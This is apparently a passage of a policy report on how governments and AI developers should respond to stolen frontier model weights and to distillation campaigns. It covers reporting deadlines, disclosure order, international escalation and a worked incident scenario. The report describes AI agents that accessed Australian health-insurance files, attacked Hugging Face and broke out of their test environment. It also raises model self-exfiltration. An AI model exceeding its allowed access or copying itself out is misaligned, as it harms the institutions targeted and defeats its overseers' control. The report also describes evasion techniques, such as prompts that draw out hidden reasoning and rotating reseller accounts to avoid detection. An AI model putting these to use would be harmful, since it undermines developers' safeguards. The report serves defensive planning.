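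| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | No |
| EU AI Act | An incident that leads to a listed harm | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Mostly no |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious breach, including weight exfiltration | 5 days from awareness | The same | Yes, for signatories |
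| CIRCIA, once the final rule applies | Substantial loss of confidentiality, in the 2024 draft | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Probably |
| SEC rule | A material cyber incident at a listed company | 4 business days from deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, if material |

The federal Key Practices of October 2026 also ask developers to report incidents, but they are voluntary.

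### The proposal for a 24-hour duty

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal duty to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would report it by calling a 24-hour line or sending a short form describing the event, its effects and the developer's response.

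This definition could cover stolen weights before anyone is injured. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to attack power companies because its filters block such requests. A leaked copy runs without those filters, which weakens the claim even if no attack has occurred.

Ortega presents 24 hours as a compromise, because developers need time to consult experts and work out whether an event must be reported, while officials may need to act quickly to contain it. He compares the deadline with those in other dangerous fields. Airlines must report accidents immediately, laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity. He also gives examples of governments acting on fast warnings, such as the closure of American airspace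 on 11 September 2001.

These comparisons show that other industries can meet short deadlines, but not that 24 hours is the right limit for AI. A grounded aircraft stays where it is, but a stolen model file could be copied out in 13 minutes, long before a developer reports the theft at 24 hours. The deadline would still help if the file was moving slowly or waiting on a rented server.

The proposal has two gaps that matter for weights. Ortega limits it to publicly released systems, so it would not cover the theft of an unreleased model, possibly the most dangerous kind. He also acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since each claim creates more events to report, and he suggests that the agency check each case before release. For weights, a simpler rule would require a report within 24 hours of any reasonable belief that someone had copied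 them, whether or not the model had been released.

### Two delays in 2026

An OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent reached the files.

OpenAI found out about the access sometime in August, after it had gone unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Even if OpenAI found out on the earliest possible date, detection took longer than reporting, at 44 days against 40. A 24-hour reporting rule would have removed most of the reporting delay but would not have shortened the time to detection.

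Gomez and colleagues describe incident reporting as a chain in which data about events informs definitions, which in turn inform the triggers for a report. A short deadline affects only the end of this chain. To shorten the whole delay, a developer would also need logs and decoys that reveal unauthorised copying.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

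A law that requires only developers to report would have produced no report from OpenAI during those first days. The same could happen with weights, because a cloud company hosting a developer's model may notice the weights being copied out before the developer does. Reporting duties should therefore cover anyone who stores a frontier model's weights. California's portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, is a partial substitute because it also takes confidential reports from the public.

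These two cases show that a government may hear about an AI incident months late, and that the first warning may come from someone other than the developer. But neither case involved a leak of weights, and two incidents at one company can't show what is typical.

### Whom to tell first

The developer should tell the government first, within hours, because only officials can seize a server or ask a foreign police force to do so. Reporting early does little harm if the developer can later withdraw the report, as nuclear sites can. The developer should tell cloud companies that hold legitimate copies of the weights at almost the same time, since the same intruder may be inside their networks.

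The developer should contact software makers next, but many of them don't need to know about the theft. The developer can use its own copy of the model to search important software for flaws, then report them as ordinary findings. Anthropic sent maintainers more than 5,000 such reports in 2026, so a few dozen more would hardly stand out. The NSA reportedly gave Microsoft this kind of private warning before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

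A vulnerability report that looks routine will probably be treated as routine, and open-source maintainers have fixed the flaws in only about an eighth of such reports. Someone at each of the most important software companies has to know that the work is urgent. The developer could tell one named person at each of these companies about the theft, and send everyone else a report of the flaw with a deadline and an offer of help.

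The size of the group matters. Suppose each person told has a 0.5% chance of letting the news out within a week, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives the week is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 90% for 20 people

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for 200 people

Project Glasswing has about 200 partners. Telling even one person at each would probably make the leak public within days, though this estimate relies on invented figures. Officials who want secrecy should start by telling only a couple of dozen people, and have a plan in case the story breaks.

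Private warnings aren't enough. Once a software maker releases an update, attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw it fixes, and a stolen model may help them do this faster. Hospitals and power companies then need to install the update quickly and take their own precautions.

An early public warning would reach them all, but it could do harm if the weights are still hard to find. People who had never heard of the leak would start looking for the file, and a thief under surveillance would learn that the theft had been discovered. Officials can limit this harm by telling people which updates to install and which precautions to take, without naming the model or saying where the file is. A vague warning can also cause confusion, as the encryption warning of December 2026 did.

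If the model weights are already on public forums, there is little reason to wait, because people looking for them can find them and the thief has nothing left to conceal. Officials should warn the public the same day.

Keeping a leak secret in order to watch the thief is the hardest choice, because the people at risk don't know it. It makes sense only for a short operation with a realistic chance of finding every copy. A named official should have to reapprove the secrecy every 48 hours, and it should end at once if the thief uses the model to attack someone. Software makers can keep fixing flaws in the meantime, which reduces the risk of waiting.

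### When to tell other governments

Gomez and colleagues published an eight-criterion framework in 2026 for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. A series of questions sorts each incident into one of three outcomes: *escalate* (international coordination), *alert* (sharing information or offering help), or *discard* (no international response). The right-hand column below applies the criteria to leaked weights and isn't part of the framework.

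| Criterion | Question | A weight leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes for self-exfiltration; doubtful for an ordinary theft |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military AI? | Might exclude a model built for the armed forces |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Was there a weight leak, a loss of developer control, or help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? | Yes, so escalate |
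| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | Connects thefts that used the same flaw |
| 5. Harm | Has severe or catastrophic harm occurred? | Usually unknown at first |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need other countries? | Yes, if a copy is on a foreign server |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Likely once copies are public |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness elsewhere? | A failed theft could justify an alert |

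A leak triggers escalation at the third criterion, before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that acting this early is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

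The conditions work well for a public leak of a dangerous model but less well for an old model, which may be weaker than models anyone can download, so its theft is unlikely to cause severe harm. The framework has no exception for such a model, and adding one would prevent needless alarms.

The order of the framework's questions also causes a problem. The first step discards any incident that AI didn't help to cause. If a burglar steals a drive containing model weights without using AI, a literal reader would discard the case before reaching the third criterion, which was written for stolen weights. Gomez and colleagues clearly intend such thefts to count, and moving that criterion to the front would fix the problem.

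They tested the framework by walking through ten cases, of which five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action. The cases included a state-sponsored cyberattack and a cluster of deepfakes but no theft of weights, so the trigger for weights is untested and rests on reasoning and the comparison with smallpox.

Health officials can warn every country about a smallpox outbreak, but a warning sent that widely about stolen weights could reach a government that stole them. Officials should first tell the country where the copy is stored, if its police are likely to help, and close allies whose intelligence services may know more. They could tell other friendly governments once software updates are ready, so that those governments can protect their hospitals and power companies. They should tell the suspected thief's government last, unless criminals or the model itself moved the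 file and that government could help stop it.

### Evidence that would favour each order

Some findings during a leak should change the order of disclosure. Private warnings should come first if searches of forums and file-sharing networks find no trace of the weights and software makers expect to finish their repairs within days. A public file whose hash matches the leaked weights would favour telling everyone at once, as would attacks on several victims through flaws that the model is known to find. Reliable intelligence that the thief has a single copy and hasn't yet used it would favour saying nothing for a short time.

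Past cases could also help test the general argument. Early public warnings would look more dangerous if records of the LLaMA torrent showed that downloads rose sharply after the first press reports. If most people who wanted the file already had it by then, secrecy would have done little to limit its spread.

The case for public warnings depends on whether they make people install updates sooner. WannaCry spread through a flaw that already had a free patch, which suggests that releasing a patch without much publicity isn't enough. CISA could compare how quickly organisations fix equally serious flaws after emergency warnings and after routine notices.

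The evidence for staying silent is mostly secret. Intelligence agencies know how often watching a data thief has led them to every copy of the stolen data, and how often it has only given the thief more time. An inspector general with access to those files could publish both totals without identifying any case.

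## Whether a distilled model calls for the same response

A rival can use distillation to come close to matching a closed model without obtaining its weights. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale since at least late 2024. Officials are more likely to face a distilled model than a stolen one, since no theft of a closed frontier model has been confirmed.

### How distillation works

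The rival starts with a model of its own, the student, and chooses a skill it wants to improve, such as repairing faulty code. It writes thousands or millions of prompts about that skill, sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the simplest version, training makes this total as small as possible:

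*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer *y* to the prompt *x*. If that probability is 0.1 for a one-word answer, the answer adds 2.3 to the total. After training raises the probability to 0.5, the same answer adds only 0.7.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a developer can also use the teacher to clean errors out of training data or grade the student's attempts at hard problems. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Many American developers hide this reasoning, but users have found prompts that draw it out. In October, Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reported that a flaw had exposed reasoning records.

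The student picks up selected skills, often imperfectly. Its size and earlier training limit what it can absorb, and the rival still needs chips to train it. If the teacher refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, the rival gets no instructions to train the student on. Outsiders can't distil a model that the developer hasn't released, though a thief could steal its weights. But general skills do transfer, and someone can use a student that is good at programming to break into networks.

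Distillation happens gradually, with no single moment of loss. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. A company can do the same with millions of answers and continue for as long as it has access. Even half of those answers can teach the model being trained a good deal, whereas half of a weight file is almost useless.

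Distillation is also common practice. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing so. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission, through accounts opened under false names.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made its accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee that studies competition with China. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI described new methods of evading its detection systems, including routing requests through third-party services to hide their origin.

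Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

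Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. That is over nine times the February total, and it came through about a seventh as many accounts. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. Some of those conversations contained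 sensitive information.

In September, three US agencies said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

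The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5's answers could have helped with later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not with the original R1 that first alarmed US officials. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the two developers' logs. Still, the campaigns very likely happened, because two rival developers and three agencies describe the same methods.

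A Chinese developer can also get Claude's or GPT's answers without opening an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers buying conversation logs from other services whose customers used American models legitimately. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see anything unusual, because real people asked the questions for their own reasons.

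China has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Its private position has been a little softer. According to The Straits Times, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

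### How much of a rival's ability it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have reasons to favour their own explanation.

A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this because the starting model and its training data are secret, the distilled answers are scattered among several American providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming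 than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, because programming skill may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS still thinks the effect is large, partly because of the volume of data. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that all the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS concludes that even a third of the exchanges' total would be vastly larger.

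The comparison doesn't hold for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which would be about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length, less than the R1 set. On the same assumption, MiniMax's share would have been at least 120 billion. The February figures therefore suggest that MiniMax used Claude much more heavily than DeepSeek did, but they cover only Claude and only the use Anthropic detected.

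Some better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI after access became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. If so, Z.AI relied on answers from American models enough for reduced access to delay its own. But that week it released another model, GLM-5.4, built on one it already had. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, so chips may matter at least as much as answers from American models.

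Distillation probably saves a competent developer months of work on particular skills. The evidence doesn't support a more exact figure or show that a developer without good engineers and many chips could catch up this way.

### What developers and governments have done

Anthropic has closed accounts throughout 2026, but resellers can open new ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out hidden reasoning, kept older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and began charging for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic said these and other measures had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

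Those are the company's own figures, and they concern reasoning rather than ordinary answers. Anthropic put its detection system's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At that rate, checking a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000.

Some of the agencies' suggestions would make it harder to notice when an honest company is wrongly suspected of distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways to make answers less useful for training, such as varying the style and showing less of the model's reasoning. Developers could also send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. An honest company might then rely on worse code than it had paid for.

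Developers and cloud companies have also begun to share signs of distillation, such as accounts that are active around the clock. Anthropic says it passes such information to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps because a campaign may spread its requests over several services, each of which receives only some of them. The main obstacle is privacy. Amazon Web Services, for instance, promises customers that it won't show their prompts or the model's answers to the model's developer.

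A developer could sue for breach of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competitors. But the developer would have to identify the company behind each false account and enforce an American judgment in China. A trade-secret claim would also be difficult, because the developer sold the answers to the people it accuses. Anthropic's February list of responses included detection, information-sharing, identity checks and technical defences, but no lawsuit.

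The federal government has responded to distillation mostly with warnings and threats. In April the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the announced plan would frighten China's developers. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

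By mid-October, Zhou reported, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on that list in response to the allegations. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. Two other federal actions this autumn hit the accused companies but did not punish distillation:

- On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the order rests on the danger of sending government data to China.
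- The Commerce Department's November rule on renting advanced chips abroad limits the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train a student, wherever the training data came from.

Congress has considered more direct measures. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. The Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using listed Chinese models and any models substantially derived from them by distillation. It was still a proposal in mid-October, and the ban wouldn't stop anyone from training such models.

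### A leak and a distilled model compared

| Question | Weight leak | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What can investigators confirm? | Whether the file left; they then know what the copy can do | Who collected answers; they must test the student to learn what it gained |
| How fast is it? | Minutes for a terabyte on a fast link | Weeks or months of requests, then training |
| Do the safeguards survive? | Refusals remain until the holder removes them; the developer's filters don't | The student has only the safeguards its own developer gives it |
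| Can the original developer still act? | Very little, once the copy is complete | It can close accounts and change answers, but can't take back those already collected |
| Is it legal? | Theft is a crime | Generally legal in itself; often breaks the terms of use, and fraud may be a separate crime |

The row on safeguards can be misleading. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections built into Claude, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar point in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That is true of how a distilled model behaves, but its training data may lack the most dangerous material, because the developer's filters were working while the rival collected the answers. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and ask the original model for that material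 directly.

The slow pace also gives the developer a chance to warn the government early, which it wouldn't have after a theft. Anthropic saw which skills MiniMax was targeting while the campaign was still running. Had those skills included finding flaws in power-station software, Anthropic could have warned the government before the student model existed.

### Emergency or trade dispute

One argument for treating a close copy as the same emergency is that the harm to victims doesn't depend on how an attacker got the model. If criminals can download a distilled model that breaks into networks as well as the original does, hospitals lose the same months of preparation as they would after a leak. Distillation also gets around the expensive protection developers have put around their weights, and other companies can freely distil more models from the copy.

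States may benefit as well as criminals. The agencies warned that advances in Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. CNAS cites reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's model. It argues that policymakers already have enough evidence to treat distillation as a serious strategic threat and shouldn't wait for precise measurement.

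However, a serious threat isn't always an emergency. The alleged campaigns have run for about two years, and a response team that stayed active throughout would be a permanent office. Closing accounts, hiding models' reasoning and restricting chips are ordinary measures, and the delay at Z.AI suggests they have some effect. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

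Emergency orders against distillation could also do a lot of damage. To stop it at once, a developer would have to cut off everyone it couldn't identify, much as Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026. China might retaliate, or might not answer a more urgent call on the new channel for AI incidents. American companies also distill Chinese models, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept that only Chinese distillation is theft. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

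The second position is stronger in most cases. Trade officials, courts and the supplier can deal with a company that gains a few months' progress in programming ability by breaking the supplier's terms. But the position does not cover the case where a distilled model is dangerous and its developer publishes the weights. Even if collecting the training data took a year, publication happens on a single day, and copies then spread as quickly as those of a leaked model.

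### What would tip a case

Officials should first check that the model is distilled. If its weights are public, the original developer can compare them directly with its own, which is more reliable than the fingerprinting that investigators must use on a closed service. If the two sets of weights match closely, the case is a leak, even if the publisher calls the model distilled.

If they don't match, the response should depend on what the model can do and who can get it. Government testers can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, remove its refusals and try it on dangerous tasks. They can then measure how much of the gap between earlier open models and the closed original it has closed:

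*g* = (*d* − *o*) / (*s* − *o*)

A distilled model can be judged by how much of the gap it closes between the best earlier open-weight model and the original model. Suppose the original can break into 80 of 100 test networks and the best earlier open-weight model can break into 40. A distilled model that breaks into 70 has closed 75% of the gap, while one that breaks into 45 has closed only 12.5%. The first would justify an emergency response if the original's ability is dangerous, but the second would not.

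A distilled model's high score on general programming or mathematics shouldn't be enough to call for the same response. Neither should a large number of exchanges with the original model, because 100 million questions about customer service may teach a model nothing dangerous. Governments should give heavy weight to whether defenders have already repaired the flaws that the distilled model finds and whether anyone has used the model in an attack.

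The government could then use only part of its emergency response to a theft. CISA could warn software makers and hospitals, and DNA synthesis companies could tighten their screening, as they would after a public leak. But there would be no thief's server to seize, and a website might reasonably refuse to remove a model that its developer had published legally. The government could ask Beijing to have the developer withdraw the model, which might slow new downloads but wouldn't remove existing copies.

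Officials can apply this test without proving distillation. A Chinese or American developer might reach the same ability independently and publish the weights, and defenders would need the same warning. Proof matters for deciding whether to impose sanctions or sue, and officials can take months over that decision.

If the rival keeps its distilled model closed, the government usually has no reason to declare an emergency, because outsiders can use the model only through a service that its developer can still monitor. That would change if intelligence showed a foreign military preparing an attack using the model. Officials would then need to know the attack's targets far more urgently than where the model's training data came from.

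## A response worked through from the first hour to the third month

Suppose an American developer finished a model two months ago and plans to release it two months from now. The model has about one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and can break into most of the practice networks the developer's testers build. About 30 trusted partners already use it to find flaws in their own software. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, a monitor flags a one-terabyte transfer from a storage server to a rented server in Finland, sent over the previous 24 hours at about 93 megabits per second. The amount matches the size of the weights, and nobody on duty can explain the transfer.

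A real developer might take longer to notice the theft than this invented one does. OpenAI didn't notice at first when its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and it took weeks to bring them under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*. The times below therefore count from discovery, and a real thief might have had the file for months by then.

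No published plan covers the whole response. PPD-41 assigns the federal roles, and the Key Practices of October 2026 cover much of the developer's technical work. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has published a framework with roles and playbooks for a company's own response. The order and deadlines of the steps are inferred from past cases, as is any step not attributed to a named plan.

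### The first hour

The developer's duty security manager has to decide whether to cut the storage servers off from the network. An unexplained transfer about the size of the model weights is reason enough, because the manager can reconnect the servers if the transfer turns out to be innocent, such as a badly documented backup. The manager shouldn't need an executive's permission to disconnect them.

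Switching the servers off would also stop an intruder, but it would erase their working memory, which may hold the only evidence of the intruder's tools and passwords. Staff should disconnect each server and copy its memory and disks before shutting it down. Copying two terabytes of memory at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. Staff should cut the power first only if they see a program deleting files. Under the Key Practices, developers should both preserve evidence and shut down the agents involved, but the order given here is an inference.

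Good logs make the investigation much faster. Cyber Security News describes a security team with a log of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker. The team used AI agents to read the log and worked out in hours what would normally take days, including which credentials the attacker had touched and which activity was a decoy. The article also warns that most organisations have never tested how they would manage without such tools. This developer may have to do without them, because it can't yet rule out that its own model moved the file.

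While the security staff work, someone else calls the FBI. The caller needs to say only that weights may have leaked, where they went and whether the transfer is still running, and can retract the report later. The FBI then has to decide whether to ask the Finnish police and the hosting company to freeze the rented server. To ask, it needs the server's address and a reasonable belief that the data is stolen.

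The FBI has little time, because the thief could download the whole file from the Finnish server in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second link. The thief may already have forwarded each part as it arrived, in which case the freeze preserves only a record of where the file went.

The FBI should ask the hosting company to freeze the server, even though this would hint to the thief that someone has noticed, and unfreezing it later wouldn't undo that. Police could instead leave the server running and watch who connects. That might identify the thief, but they could also lose the only copy within reach.

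### The first day

At 11 a.m. the Finnish police give the FBI a copy of the server's disk. The file's hash matches that of the developer's weights. Connection records show that another machine, in a country whose police don't cooperate, downloaded the whole file before the freeze. The developer's logs and the Finnish disk are independent sources, so officials can treat the leak as confirmed.

The FBI and CISA then request a Unified Coordination Group, which PPD-41 lets them do without waiting for the White House. The FBI leads by default. A named White House official settles any dispute that lasts more than an hour, although PPD-41 sets no such deadline.

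Nobody knows yet who has the file, and acting on a wrong guess could do serious harm. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants who blamed China wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, while those who blamed a rogue AI agent wanted China's help to lock down networks, and the government couldn't easily do both.

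The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. A government's response on the first day of a leak should consist mostly of such steps. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, so the exercises are better evidence of how informed analysts reason than of what a real president's advisers would do.

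Officials also need a written estimate of how much time the leak has cost. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. The developer planned to hold this model for four months and lost it after two, so a public leak would bring its abilities forward by

4 + (4 to 7) − 2 = 6 to 9 months

The estimate will affect how far officials are willing to go. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left to respond to a rival's AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. If officials write down the estimate and its assumptions, others can challenge them before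 anyone bypasses a safeguard.

An official focused on catching the thief might overlook sanctions or allies. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, offer questions to guide decisions across law enforcement, diplomacy, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. They wrote the questions for AI-enabled cyberattacks in general, but a coordination group could use them as a checklist on the first afternoon.

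### Whether to withdraw the model

By Tuesday evening the developer has to decide whether its 30 partners may keep using the model. A long suspension would hurt defenders without hurting the thief, though many executives would want to switch the model off until they understood what had happened.

Investigators may also need a capable model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked some of the Hugging Face staff's work because it looked like an attempted attack. The staff used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. A developer could prepare for this by approving investigators in advance and loosening its safeguards for them.

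The developer should suspend access for a few hours while staff check whether the intruder reached the machines that serve the partners. If those machines are clean, the partners can return under tighter identity checks. If the intruder is still there, or if the model may have copied itself, the suspension should continue, and the partners would need another strong model, perhaps from a competitor.

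### Testing the stolen model

The government can't decide whom to warn until it knows what the model can do for someone who has removed its refusals. Specialists from NIST's AI centre and the developer should remove the refusals from a copy and test it on machines with no outside connection. Few people should have access to this copy, because it would be even more useful to a thief than the stolen one.

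In a June report on Chinese AI, CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Three days is also a reasonable target for a first test of the leaked model, since testers would not need to publish the results. They could run the model against practice networks they already have and see which kinds of software it attacks best.

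A fast test can easily miss something. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20. If the testers make 20 attempts, the chance that they never see it succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Practice networks also tend to be easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers now need more realistic assessments with active defenders, though these cost much more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

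Officials should therefore run both kinds of test. A success in the first three days is enough reason to warn the makers of the software concerned. After a failure, officials should wait for the realistic test, which might take until the end of the first month, before cancelling a warning or lowering the severity rating.

### The first week

The case could now develop in two ways, which call for the same steps in a different order. In one, an allied intelligence service learns on Thursday that a foreign spy agency has the file, and searches of forums and file-sharing networks find no trace of it. In the other, someone posts a torrent link on Wednesday night and thousands of people start downloading the file.

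| Order | Theft by a foreign service | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence agencies look for copies and watch how the thief uses them | CISA warns the public, and websites remove the file |
| 2 | A couple of dozen people at software companies learn of the theft | Software makers and hospitals get technical details the same day |
| 3 | Allies learn of it, then the organisations the thief is targeting | Other governments receive the file's hash and the warning |
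| 4 | The White House decides whether to accuse the thief's government | The developer gives more defenders access to the model |
| 5 | CISA warns the public once the main repairs are ready | The FBI continues to look for whoever posted the file |

Once anyone can download the weights, warning the public moves from last priority to first because secrecy no longer protects anything. Identifying the thief can wait until last, since defenders need the same repairs whoever posted the file. CISA needs only to match a sample of the file to the developer's weights before it issues the warning. It can't take the warning back, but a correct match makes an embarrassing false alarm unlikely.

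If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the worst conflict is over whether to keep watching the thief or warn its likely targets. Suppose that on Saturday analysts see the thief's computers probing software that regional power companies use. The FBI and the intelligence agencies want to watch for three more days, while CISA wants to warn the companies now.

The White House official should side with CISA. A spy agency will have made backups by Saturday, so three more days of watching are very unlikely to reveal every copy. Watching also shows what the thief plans to attack, but that helps only if someone warns the targets. CISA can send the power companies a notice about the vulnerable software without mentioning a stolen model. The thief may still guess the reason, and the agencies could permanently lose their view of the thief's computers. Officials should accept that risk when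 an attack could leave a city without power.

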